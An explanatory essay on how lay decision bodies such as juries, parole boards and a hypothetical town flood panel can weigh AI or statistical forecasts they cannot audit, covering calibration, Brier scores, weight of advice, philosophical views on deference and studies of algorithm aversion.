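# How lay decision bodies should weigh machine forecasts they cannot audit

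## What is a lay body asked to do when it is given a machine forecast?

A lay decision body that receives a machine forecast has to decide how much weight to give it, and then make its decision. The body's members are not experts in the method behind the forecast and can rarely check the number themselves. A machine forecast is a probability or estimate of an unknown outcome that comes from a statistical model or an AI system, such as a 30% chance that a prisoner will reoffend within two years. Statistical models have produced such numbers for decades, but AI systems that forecast political and economic events are newer. Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that, on one public benchmark, the best AI systems specialised for the task now score about level with superforecasters, who are people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts in open competitions.

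For example, a town flood panel might have nine members, including a shopkeeper, a nurse, two farmers and a retired teacher. On a Thursday evening, an AI system that the county bought gives the panel a forecast of an 80% chance that the river will overflow its banks by Saturday night. The panel can put up temporary barriers and move the residents of a riverside care home, or wait. None of the members can tell why the figure is 80% rather than 50%.

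### Who is in this position

Trial juries, citizens' assemblies, lay magistrates, parole boards and local councils can all be in the flood panel's position. "Lay" here means only that the members lack expertise in the method behind the forecast. A parole panel may include a judge or a psychologist and still have nobody who could audit a risk model.

These bodies have very different amounts of time. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *About Magistrates' courts* describes magistrates as trained, unpaid members of their community. They work part-time and hear the less serious criminal cases in twos or threes, with a legal adviser who helps them with the law but not with statistics. A jury sits for one trial. In a citizens' assembly, citizens chosen by lot hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations, typically over several weekends. A citizens' jury is a small citizens' assembly. A council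 stays in office for years, so it may see many forecasts from the same model and find out how they turned out.

Lay bodies also differ in their power to ask questions. An assembly can usually question the experts who present a model, and a council can pay for a second opinion. A parole panel in England and Wales can question the prisoner and the professionals who wrote the reports, but the people who built the risk tool seldom attend the hearing. Jurors have the least freedom, because the lawyers examine the witnesses and an English juror with a question has to pass a note to the judge.

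Some lay bodies must also give reasons for their decisions. Parole panels give them in writing. Magistrates, who follow structured decision-making processes according to the Magistrates' Association's *About Magistrates*, have to give them for some decisions, and the Judicial College's *Adult Court Bench Book* (2020) has a section on the reasons for finding an exception to the right to bail. An English jury gives none. In the leading judgment on that practice, *Case of Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the complaint of a man convicted by a Belgian jury that he could not tell why he had been found guilty. The UK government had argued, as the Law Gazette reported, that a British jury needs no reasons because its verdict follows a detailed summing-up by the judge. The court does not require jurors always to give reasons, and accepts that a judge's directions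 and precise questions to the jury can make up for their absence. A reader may be able to tell from a parole panel's written reasons whether it relied on a risk score, but cannot tell this from a bare verdict of guilty.

### Three ways a forecast can be unauditable

A forecast is unauditable when the body cannot inspect the data, code or reasoning behind it, or could inspect them but not judge them. In 2016, Jenna Burrell distinguished three types of opacity in machine learning. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a work on AI in medicine, lists them as intentional concealment, technical illiteracy and cognitive mismatch. Each type would give the flood panel a different problem.

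The company that sells the system may keep its workings secret. This obstacle is legal and commercial, and a contract, a court order or an inspector sworn to confidentiality could remove it.

Or the company may have published everything, including its code and river-gauge data, in a form that a hydrologist could work through but the nine members could not. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), which is mostly about soldiers, stresses that opacity depends on the user as much as on the system, so the same model can be understandable in principle and opaque in practice. The panel could ask a hydrologist to read the code. It would then have to decide how far to trust the hydrologist, whom it also cannot check, though that is a more familiar problem.

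In the remaining case, nobody can follow the reasoning, including the people who built the system. A large neural network turns rainfall and river levels into "80%" through a vast number of small arithmetical steps. All the steps can be inspected, but none means much to a human reader. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that this is a lasting property of such systems, and that the explanations other software produces for them afterwards often work as "plausible rationalizations". That judgment is sweeping, given how varied these methods are. Still, a fluent paragraph of reasons printed under the 80% may not describe how the system arrived at it, and the panel cannot tell from the paragraph alone whether it does.

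Even after a complete audit, the panel would not know whether the river will flood, which is its main question. The members decide on Thursday and find out on Saturday. Some bodies never find out. A parole board that keeps a prisoner inside, for example, will not learn what that person would have done outside. Even on Saturday, the panel can learn only a little about whether the forecast was good, because a dry weekend is compatible with an 80% chance of a flood. *Forecast verification*, a reference site by meteorologists, says that a single probability forecast is difficult to verify and that the usual practice is to test a whole set of them against what happened.

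### What makes an 80% forecast good

The number has a plain meaning over a set of forecasts. Höltgen (2026) writes in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that one expects roughly 60 of 100 events forecast at 60% to occur, and roughly 90 of 100 events forecast at 90%. A forecaster whose probabilities match the frequencies in this way is calibrated. If the flood panel's system is calibrated, the river floods on about 80 of every 100 occasions when the system gives 80%, but calibration does not show which occasions those will be.

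Forecast probabilities can differ greatly from how often the event actually happens. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) examined 85 rain forecasts. When the forecast chance of rain was 80% or more, it rained only about half the time.

Glenn Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, is better known for the score he proposed in the same paper. The Brier score, in its usual modern form, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. (Brier's own version runs from 0 to 2, so its values are double today's.) For the flood forecast:

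- If the river floods, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- If it does not, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.
- If the system is calibrated, its 80% forecasts average 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.
- A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25, whatever the river does.

Forecasters score best, on average, when they announce the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 80% but announces 100%, to sound more decisive, can expect an average penalty of 0.20 instead of 0.16, because the one forecast in five that misses is now penalized a full point.

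Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Suppose the town has records of 100 past occasions when the river ran high, and that it flooded on 20 of them. The base rate, meaning how often such events happen before anything is known about the particular case, is 20%. A retired engineer who said "20%" every time would have been perfectly calibrated, but the panel could have got that figure from the town archive. Now suppose that the AI system gave 80% on 20 of the occasions, of which 16 brought floods, and 5% on the other 80, of which 4 did. The system is calibrated too, but it also shows discrimination, meaning that it generally gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Its Brier score is 0.07 and the engineer's is 0.16, where lower is better.

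Real forecasts show the same pattern. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026), a study of Italian football matches, found that a base-rate forecast was almost perfectly calibrated but had almost no discrimination. It also compared a statistical model with the betting market. Both were well calibrated, but the market's probabilities were sharper, meaning further from the middle, and its forecasts were better overall. The model's weaker performance was not a reason to distrust its probabilities.

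Foster and Hart (2022) conclude in *Calibeating* that expertise should be judged by the Brier score and not by calibration alone, partly because a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can follow a mechanical procedure that guarantees calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does. They split the Brier score into sorting, which measures how alike the days with the same forecast are, and labelling, which measures how closely that forecast matches how often it rained on those days. Suppose it rains every other day. Someone who always says 50% has perfect labels, no sorting and a score of 0.25. Someone who says 75% before each wet day and 25% before each dry one has the wrong labels but a better score of 0.0625, and a listener who noticed the pattern could read 75 as 100 and 25 as 0 and predict every day correctly. Anyone with the record can correct the labels afterwards, but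 doing so doesn't fix poor sorting.

Calibration still matters to a panel that has to act on the number without adjusting it. *On Individual Risk* (2014) treats calibration as a minimal "sanity check". That seems about right, because failing it indicates a problem with the forecaster, but a forecaster with no skill can pass.

A low Brier score doesn't prove much by itself either. If a river floods on one day in a hundred, a person who says 1% every day will score about 0.01. *Forecast verification* warns that the rarer the event, the easier it is to get a good score without skill. Forecasters therefore compare a score with that of a baseline, a simple forecast that they must beat. The usual formula is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's score to the baseline's. With the engineer as the baseline, the flood system gets 1 − 0.07/0.16, or about 0.56, so it removes a little over half of the engineer's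 error. Brier made a similar comparison in 1950 with ten actual forecasts. Rain fell on three of the ten occasions, and on his doubled scale the forecasts scored 0.19, while someone who said 30% each time would have scored 0.42.

### Why "more trust" is the wrong goal

Each member of the panel had some view of the river before the forecast arrived. Suppose the nurse thought the chance of a flood was 40%, heard the system's 80%, and settled on 50%. The nurse has moved 10 points out of a possible 40. Psychologists call this share the weight of advice:

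weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight here is 0.25. A person who ignores the advice scores 0 and a person who adopts it outright scores 1. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that the weight can fall outside that range and becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. For example, a farmer who began at 78%, received a forecast of 80% and ended at 82% would have a weight of 2.

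*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it was poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice was good. These figures are for individuals, since the analysis left out the few results on pairs and groups. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) point out in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* that a mean weight of 0.3 could come from someone who ignores the advice seven times in ten and adopts it fully the other three. Similarly, an average weight of one third on a nine-member flood panel could mean that every member moved a third of the way towards the forecast, or that three adopted it fully and six ignored it.

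The weight a person gives a forecast does not show whether they were wise to move toward it. Researchers call following wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is better than one's own judgment and not otherwise. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure it and concluded that people's ratings of their own trust do not reveal whether they rely on a system appropriately. A person can express great trust in a system that merely agrees with them, or distrust a system and use it because there is nothing else. Agreement is also a poor guide to reliance. If the teacher already expected a flood, saying "yes" to the forecast does not show that the teacher relied on it. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments recorded people's own answers before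 showing them the machine's.

So a campaign to make the nine members trust the system more would be misguided, because it would raise the weight they give to every forecast, good or bad. They would under-rely on the system less but over-rely on it more, and whether the town benefited would depend on how the system's accuracy compared with the members' own.

These terms are hard to apply to probabilities. The experiments that Raees and Papangelis describe sort advice into correct and incorrect, but a forecast of an 80% chance of rain on Saturday is neither if Saturday turns out dry. For a forecast, "wrong" has to mean something like "worse than the members' own judgment over a run of similar cases". There are formulas for combining a forecast with one's own estimate, but they also require some idea of how accurate each is, which is hard for the body to get when it cannot audit the forecast.

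### Forecasting the flood and deciding what to do

Even if the panel fully accepts the 80% forecast, it still has to decide whether to act. If the barriers and the move would cost £50,000 and would prevent £500,000 of damage in a flood, acting pays whenever the chance of a flood is above 10%, so debating whether the true figure is 80% or 60% would not change the decision. If the same measures cost £450,000, the threshold is 90%, and 80% is too low to justify them. Meteorologists call this threshold the cost/loss ratio. It differs from one user to the next, so the same forecast may be worth a great deal to the care home and nothing to a farmer whose cattle are already on high ground. *Forecast verification* separates the quality of a forecast from its value for the same reason, and gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is excellent in quality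 but has almost no value.

The stakes also affect what kind of calibration the panel should want. Höltgen shows that calibrated forecasts let people predict how well a policy will serve them overall, provided the forecasts are calibrated separately within each group of events that matter equally. Suppose a system makes 100 forecasts of 80%, half for farmland and half for the town, where the care home stands. If the predicted event happened in all 50 farmland cases but only 30 of the town cases, the system would look perfectly calibrated at 80 out of 100, even though the right figure for the town was 60%.

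In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, with a storm coming, whose AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The path is shorter, but it has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. Benk and Sokol argue that asking whether the hiker trusted the tool to the right degree misses what went wrong, because the question presumes a known right answer and a fixed set of options, and many real decisions have neither. They propose judging how a decision was made instead of how it turned out, but admit that many people will find this absurd when the hiker has been hurt.

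Their objection is weaker against the flood forecast itself, because by Sunday the whole town will know whether the river topped its banks. It is stronger when the panel considers whether frail residents would be safer staying upstairs than travelling at night, and whether anyone has thought to ask the reservoir upstream to hold back water.

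## How much weight does a forecast deserve from someone who cannot check it?

The philosopher John Hardwig argues that a layperson who relies on an expert must do so blindly, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, agrees that the layperson lacks those reasons but denies that the reliance must be blind. The flood panel cannot follow a hydrologist's reasons for expecting a flood, but it may have good reasons of its own to think they are sound, such as the hydrologist's long run of successful forecasts. The weight a forecast deserves depends on how strong those indirect reasons are and on whether the panel knows anything that the forecast leaves out.

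In Goldman's problem, a novice with no opinion worth relying on hears two experts disagree. The flood panel has only one adviser, a machine, and its nine members know the river a little. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to judge human experts, and the list needs some changes before the panel can use it.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

The experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice. Most of the premises are "esoteric", meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true, and the novice also cannot easily judge whether they support the conclusion. But a novice can watch how the debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, that is some evidence that the first has greater expertise, even if the novice cannot assess the answers. Goldman distrusts quick and smooth replies, though, because skilled debaters and well-coached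 witnesses can give them too. Machine forecasts provide almost none of this evidence. A purely statistical flood model offers no arguments, and an AI system that writes can produce a fluent answer to any objection, whether or not the forecast is sound.

Agreement among experts is worth more, but only if they reached their opinions at least partly independently. Goldman imagines a guru whose disciples believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand disciples add nothing to the guru's word, even if the guru is usually right. Suppose that experts X and Y both predict a flood. The strength of their joint evidence is the product of two ratios:

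- how often X predicts a flood when one comes, divided by how often X predicts one when none comes;
- how often Y goes along with X's prediction when it is right, divided by how often Y goes along with it when it is wrong.

If forecaster Y repeats forecaster X's mistakes as readily as X's successes, Y's agreement adds no evidence. Suppose the base rate of floods is 20% and X is four times as likely to predict a flood when one is coming as when none is. X's prediction then raises the chance of a flood to 50%. If Y agrees with X 90% of the time whether X is right or wrong, the chance stays at 50%. If Y agrees with 90% of X's correct predictions but only 30% of the wrong ones, Y's agreement raises it to 75%. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that non-independent opinions can add weight and that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption, but the practical warning is hard to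 dismiss for machines. Five AI systems may have learned from much the same data and make the same mistakes, so five forecasts of 80% may be worth little more than one.

Experts can still appraise a machine by testing it, even though it has no degree or professional licence. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that most lay users will have to depend on certifiers, meaning established institutions that assess systems against recognised standards and are themselves open to public scrutiny. Their main example is a robot that maps radiation for the police in places such as a suspected bomb laboratory. The map is designed for radiation from solid objects, but in a contaminated laboratory the radiation may come from something else. An officer could not discover this from the map, but a certifier with the developers' list of design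 choices and foreseeable problems could make sure that the training covered it.

Goldman also advises novices to look at an expert's interests. He cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs that found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of reports sponsored by non-profits and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, lists freedom from social and economic pressure as one attraction of deferring to a machine. That is true of the machine, but the company that sells it has an interest in the sale, so the panel should ask who chose and paid for the tests.

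The remaining kind of evidence is the track record, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best. He argues that novices can check some of an expert's past answers without the expertise needed to produce them, because a statement can be out of a novice's reach at one time and within it later. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. Likewise, anyone by the river on Saturday night can see whether it has flooded. Goldman is most impressed by correct answers to questions with innumerable possible answers, such as which series of steps will land a spacecraft on the moon, because nobody gets those right by luck. "Will it flood by Saturday?" has only two possible answers, so the panel would need a long series of forecasts to rule out luck.

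A machine is easier to judge by its track record than a person is, because it can forecast several hundred past weekends in an afternoon. This is a fair test as long as its data did not already include the outcomes. But the people weighing a forecast may not have access to the results. As Goldman points out, a juror cannot leave the courtroom to look up an expert witness's record.

### Should the forecast replace the panel's own reasons?

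Suppose the evidence convinces the panel that the system forecasts floods better than its members do. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who wrote a 2012 book on epistemic authority, would have them set their own opinions aside. An epistemic authority is, roughly, someone much better placed than you to know about a subject. According to Jäger's *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Zagzebski holds that when you learn what an authority believes, you should adopt the belief and let it replace all your earlier reasons on the question. Philosophers call this preemption. *Epistemic Authority*, a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reports that she counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, so the flood system could qualify.

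An authority can be right more often than you are and still lack information you have, so mixing in your own opinion does not always make the result less accurate. The main argument for preemption, which is based on track records, depends on the false claim that it always does. A farmer may be a poor forecaster but have walked past the bridge an hour ago and seen a fallen tree damming the river. The panel would be foolish to discard that fact, which the system does not have, even though the system is better on average.

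The rival "total evidence" view treats the authority's word as a strong reason that people should weigh alongside their own. Lange lists Jennifer Lackey among its defenders, although her position is more qualified. In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016), Lackey argues that people should not have a general policy of either adding an authority's reasons to their own or replacing their own with them. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), she adds the case of an expert who preys on those who defer. Followers who have set aside all their own reasons are poorly equipped to notice what is happening.

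Defenders of preemption can answer part of this. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann says that outrageousness alone is no reason for laypeople to reject an expert judgment, because some judgments that strike them as outrageous are true. But he thinks laypeople can still reject some of these judgments rationally. It helps to separate evidence about the river from evidence about the forecaster. If the system gave 80% in a drought, a strict follower of Zagzebski could not count the low water against the forecast, since that is one of the reasons the forecast replaces. But the follower could count a broken river gauge against it, because a broken gauge is a reason to stop treating the system as an authority. This distinction is reasonable in theory, but in practice the panel's only sign that the gauge has broken may be that the forecast doesn't fit the river.

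Lange applies the dispute to AI and comes down on Lackey's side. He thinks that the old objections to preemption become more serious with machines, because they do not hesitate or show self-doubt, and because a user who knows their general success may assume that they have already considered everything. His rule is to defer to a system of proven reliability unless one of four conditions holds:

- the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself;
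- there are signs of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

This rule is useful as a checklist, and its last item covers the farmer's tree. But the panel can use it only to decide whether to defer, not how far to move from 80% because of the tree.

Some philosophers deny that a machine can be an expert at all. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that high predictive accuracy does not give an AI system genuine epistemic expertise, and so rejects the idea that people are obliged to rely on such a system. Responding to a similar argument in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) say that the comparison between AI and experts is meant to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not to prove that it is an expert. They also suggest that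 AI may be both a scientific instrument and an expert. This dispute makes little difference to how much weight a forecast deserves, since a sailor would be wrong to ignore a good barometer even though it does not understand the weather.

### Is reliability enough?

The barometer also suggests why opacity might not matter. According to process reliabilism, a theory Goldman put forward in 1979, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows how the process works. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, adapt the theory to computer simulations, which run through too many steps for any person to check. Under their version, called computational reliabilism, scientists may believe a simulation's output provided that the simulation is reliable.

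Goldman's original theory does not require a believer to have evidence that the process behind a belief is reliable, but Durán and Formanek do require it, and they name four sources. The first combines verification, which checks that the program solves its equations correctly, with validation, which compares its results with real-world measurements. The second is robustness analysis, which tests whether models built differently give the same result. The third is the history of successes and failures, and the fourth is expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak by itself. Each source has to be reliable too, and they admit that they cannot say where this chain of requirements ends. Nearly all of this evidence lies outside the program's inner workings, so a lay panel can use it without auditing the program, but apart from the history of results, the panel would have to get most of it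 from others.

The most serious objection comes from Paul Humphreys, the philosopher whose definition of opacity Durán and Formanek use. Reliability in their sense depends on how often a process gets things right, and Humphreys argues that a single error can be bad enough to end our trust while barely changing that frequency. Durán takes the objection seriously in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) and illustrates it with the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket. About 37 seconds after launch, the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself because software from the older Ariane 4 tried to store a number too large for the space available. The same software had worked on the Ariane 4, so by frequency alone it was reliable.

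Durán replies by separating random faults from systematic ones. If a program makes the same grave error when rerun under similar conditions, bad luck probably isn't the cause, and one should look for the ground of trust that was inadequate, incorrect or missing. In one of his cases, a tool that scores patients for drug misuse flagged a patient because prescriptions for the patient's pets were under the owner's name, and nobody had checked whether the tool could distinguish these from the patient's own. This is sensible advice for engineers, but it mostly applies after the damage, when the flood panel has already decided not to move the care home. Some cases also cannot be rerun, as Durán acknowledges of the rocket.

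Humphreys's objection also applies to ordinary accuracy scores. Suppose the system gives a 2% chance of a flood on the one night in a thousand when the care home floods. Its Brier score for that night is 0.96, close to the worst possible, but this adds less than 0.001 to its average over the thousand nights. Reliabilism can still be defended against the objection if reliability is measured by the right errors, so the panel should ask how the system did on the nights that mattered most as well as overall.

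Schmidt and Blatt raise a different objection, that Durán and Formanek ascribe reliability to the wrong thing. The whole process that leads to someone's belief has to be reliable, and part of that process takes place in the person. When a robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may conclude that a door is certainly there, while someone who knows the software will be more careful. A well-calibrated flood system therefore does not guarantee well-founded beliefs in a panel that reads an 80% forecast as "it will flood".

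### When to adopt the machine's number

Suppose the panel put the chance of a flood at 30% before it saw the forecast, and the system then gives 80%. In the case most favourable to the machine, where the system is calibrated and makes proper use of everything the panel knows, the panel should move all the way to 80%. Its doubts came from facts already reflected in the 80%, so giving them further weight would count them twice. When such a system gives 80%, the river floods just as often whether the panel is doubtful or alarmed.

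Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, describes complete deference as treating an adviser as a guru, which roughly means believing what you expect the adviser would believe if the adviser also had your extra evidence. Here the extra evidence is the fallen tree blocking the bridge, so the panel wants the forecast the system would give with the blockage included. If the software allows it, somebody should enter the blockage and run the forecast again. If nobody can, the panel has to combine the system's forecast with its own judgement.

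### Combining two probabilities

The calculation is easier in odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 80% is odds of 4, and 30% is odds of about 0.43. If both figures are calibrated, and the panel's evidence and the machine's are independent given the outcome, then

combined odds = panel's odds × machine's odds ÷ base-rate odds

The machine's data and the panel's observations are "independent given the outcome" if they are unrelated among the weekends when the river floods, and also among the weekends when it doesn't. When this condition holds, the second expert in Goldman's example adds the most reliable kind of support, a separate look at the same question.

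The division is there because each figure already contains the base rate. The panel began, at least implicitly, from how often the river floods and adjusted for what it had noticed, and the machine did the same with its own data. Multiplying their odds puts the base rate in twice, so one copy has to come out. With the panel at 30% and the machine at 80%, the answer depends heavily on what that base rate is:

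| Base rate | Panel's evidence multiplies the odds by | Machine's evidence multiplies the odds by | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.43 | 4 | 63% |
| 30% | 1 | 9.3 | 80% |
| 20% | 1.7 | 16 | 87% |

The rarer floods are, the higher the combined figure, because the meaning of the panel's 30% depends on the base rate. If half of all such weekends bring a flood, a panel at 30% has noticed something reassuring, and its opinion pulls the machine's figure down. If only one in five does, as in the town's archive, the panel has noticed something worrying. The panel's evidence and the machine's are then separate reasons to raise the same low starting figure, and together they justify going higher than either did alone. If the panel's figure equals the base rate, its members have added nothing to the archive, and the machine's 80% stands. Averaging 30% and 80% would give 55% in every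 row, whatever the base rate.

The rule is easy to misuse. If the panel members arrived at 30% by listening to the same weather bulletin that the system uses, their evidence is not independent, and the rule counts the bulletin twice. With a base rate of 20%, it would still return 87%, although the right answer might be no higher than 80%. Lay people also seldom have a record of how well calibrated their probabilities are. If the panel's 30% is only a guess, it deserves no more influence than the base rate, and the estimate returns to 80%.

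### Weighting two estimates

Some machine forecasts are quantities, such as how high the river will rise in centimetres. The panel can then take a weighted average, with weight w on the machine's estimate and 1 − w on its own. Provided that neither runs consistently too high or too low, the weight that makes the average squared error as small as possible is

w = [s(panel)² − r × s(panel) × s(machine)] ÷ [s(panel)² + s(machine)² − 2 × r × s(panel) × s(machine)]

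Here s is the typical size of each one's errors (their standard deviation), and r is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall exactly together.

If the panel is typically off by 20 cm, the machine by 10 cm, and their errors are unrelated, the machine's weight w is 400 ÷ 500, or 0.8. The weighted average is then typically off by about 9 cm, about a centimetre better than the machine alone, so the track-record argument for preemption fails in this case. If the correlation r between their errors is 0.5, however, w is 300 ÷ 300, or 1, and the panel's estimate adds nothing.

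That second result restates the earlier case in which the machine has all the panel's information. If both use their information properly, the panel's error is the machine's error plus a further error from the information the panel lacks. With errors of 20 for the panel and 10 for the machine, this gives a correlation of exactly 0.5. At higher correlations, the formula gives the machine a weight greater than 1. At r = 0.7, for example, w is about 1.2, which places the combined estimate beyond the machine's, on the side away from the panel's. Only a very good estimate of r would justify this, so a lay body should stop at 1.

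Lackey is right that neither adding nor replacing works as a general policy, since the correct choice depends on how far the errors overlap. But Zagzebski's rule of replacing one's own estimate with the machine's has a practical merit that the philosophical dispute tends to hide, which is that it prevents people from giving the machine too little weight. Suppose the person's typical error is 20 cm, the machine's is 10 cm, and the errors are unrelated. Averaging the two estimates then does better than adopting the machine's outright only if the machine's gets a weight between 0.6 and 1. Equal weights give a typical error of about 11 cm, compared with 10 cm for the machine alone. People in experiments usually move less than halfway towards advice, and anyone who did so here would have been better off copying the machine.

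The formula also gives the panel's opinion substantial weight when the machine is not much better. If both are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5 for any correlation between their errors below 1. Even a machine with errors twice as large as the panel's deserves a weight of 0.2 if the errors are unrelated. The inputs are hard to get. A vendor may be able to supply s(machine), but s(panel) and r require the panel's own past estimates, written down before it saw the machine's. A council that meets every winter could collect these, but a jury could not.

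### When the weight cannot change the decision

The panel can often avoid the problem, because it only needs to know whether the probability of a flood, p, is above the cost/loss threshold. If protective measures cost C and would prevent a loss of L, acting costs C whether or not there is a flood, while waiting costs p × L on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when p is greater than C ÷ L. L includes only the avoidable loss, so if a flood would do £800,000 of damage and the barriers would prevent £500,000 of it, L is £500,000.

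Suppose the panel estimates a probability of 30% and the machine forecasts 80%. A member who gives the forecast no weight stays at 30%, and one who gives it full weight moves to 80%. If the threshold for acting is 10%, both should vote to act, and if it is 90%, both should vote to wait. In either case, they don't need to agree on how much to trust the machine.

The right probability can, though, lie outside the range between the panel's figure and the machine's. With a base rate of 20% and independent evidence, the combined probability was 87%. If the measures cost £425,000, the threshold is 85%, so neither figure alone would justify acting, but the combined probability would. A dispute over weight is harmless only when every answer the panel could reasonably reach, including the combined one, falls on the same side of the threshold.

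When the threshold falls inside the range, members have reason to debate how far to trust the machine, but they can narrow the question. Suppose the measures cost £300,000, so that the threshold is 60%. Members who average the two probabilities then need to decide only whether the machine deserves a weight above 0.6. A wrong choice also loses less when the right figure is near the threshold. If the right figure is 63%, waiting costs about £316,000 on average and acting costs £300,000, so the wrong choice loses about £16,000. If it is 87%, the wrong choice loses about £136,000.

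High stakes can justify acting on a less reliable forecast. Schmidt and Blatt argue that the more harm an error could do, the more reliable a process has to be before anyone bases beliefs on it. That is right for a police officer deciding whether a room is safe to enter. But a flood panel that acted only on highly reliable forecasts would leave the care home residents in the path of the water. Greater avoidable harm raises L and lowers the threshold for moving them, so a mediocre forecast may be enough.

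For a parole board the threshold is harder to set, because much of the harm from acting on a high risk score falls on the prisoner who stays in prison. Smart, James and colleagues argue that where using a model requires moral justification, its reliability cannot provide it, and that the justification has to come from a decision process people build around the output. The board cannot work out from an accuracy figure how many months of one person's liberty are worth a given reduction in the risk to others. Members who seem to disagree about the risk tool may disagree about this instead, and the chair can find out by asking each of them what probability of reoffending would be enough to refuse release.

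## Do people give machine forecasts too little weight or too much?

People make both mistakes. In experiments, they have abandoned statistical models that forecast better than they did and followed AI advice that was wrong every time. The direction of their error depends partly on whether they have seen the machine make mistakes and whether anyone tells them the right answer afterwards. Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people give a machine's advice less weight than the same advice from a human, and algorithm appreciation when they give it more.

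### Watching a model make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named the first of these patterns in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), which reports five studies with about 2,400 people. In the first study, participants played a business school's admissions officer and used application data to forecast how well real students had done, as a percentile of their class. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data. One group began by watching the model forecast 15 students and seeing each true result, a second made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the results, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay, and made ten forecasts. They earned $1 for each forecast that counted and was within 5 percentiles of the truth.

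The model missed by about 22 percentiles on average, and the participants by about 27. Yet people who had watched the model forecast were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. The same thing happened when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, and in two studies where people ranked US states by their number of departing air passengers, although the model made only about half as much error as the humans there. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both forecasters saw the model do better, but the group who saw both was still among the least likely to choose it.

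The model's errors cost it more confidence than people's own larger errors cost them. On a five-point scale, the control group in the first study rated its confidence in the model at 3.04, while those who had watched only the model rated it at 2.49. Confidence in one's own forecasts was 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among people who had seen only their own results, a difference small enough to be chance. People may also have hoped for too much. In the larger airline study, the control group expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it placed 6. (They expected about 17 from themselves, when people actually managed about 2.)

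"Aversion" is a strong word for some of these results. In the larger airline study, some people thought the model more likely than themselves to make a perfect forecast. Of these, 63% bet on it if they had not seen it perform and 55% if they had, so most still used it. But even a modest fall in the use of a good model matters to a body that relies on the same system every winter. For example, a council may drop a flood system after two false alarms, even though its own members would have raised four.

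### Letting people adjust the forecast

The same three researchers then looked for a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). They asked people to forecast the maths test scores of 20 high school students, again in percentiles, and told them that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose to use them. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose to use them.

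How far people could adjust the forecasts hardly affected whether they chose the model. In a later study with 816 people online, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 71% when the limit was 5, and 68% when it was 2. Those limited to 2 percentiles moved the forecasts by 1.33 on average. All three groups that could adjust the model made smaller errors than the group that could not, because more of their members used it.

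Giving people more freedom to change the forecasts helped less. In a version of the airline task, participants who could replace 10 of the model's 20 forecasts outright were just as willing to choose the model, but they forecast no better overall than people who could change nothing. Some of them chose replacements that were far from the model's forecasts.

Letting people adjust a forecast by up to two points reduces its accuracy very little and can get them to use a good model. It would probably get them to use a bad one too, because they are won over by having some control. It also wouldn't help the farmer who has seen a fallen tree damming the river, because taking proper account of the tree might mean moving the forecast by 10 or 15 points.

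### The same advice under two labels

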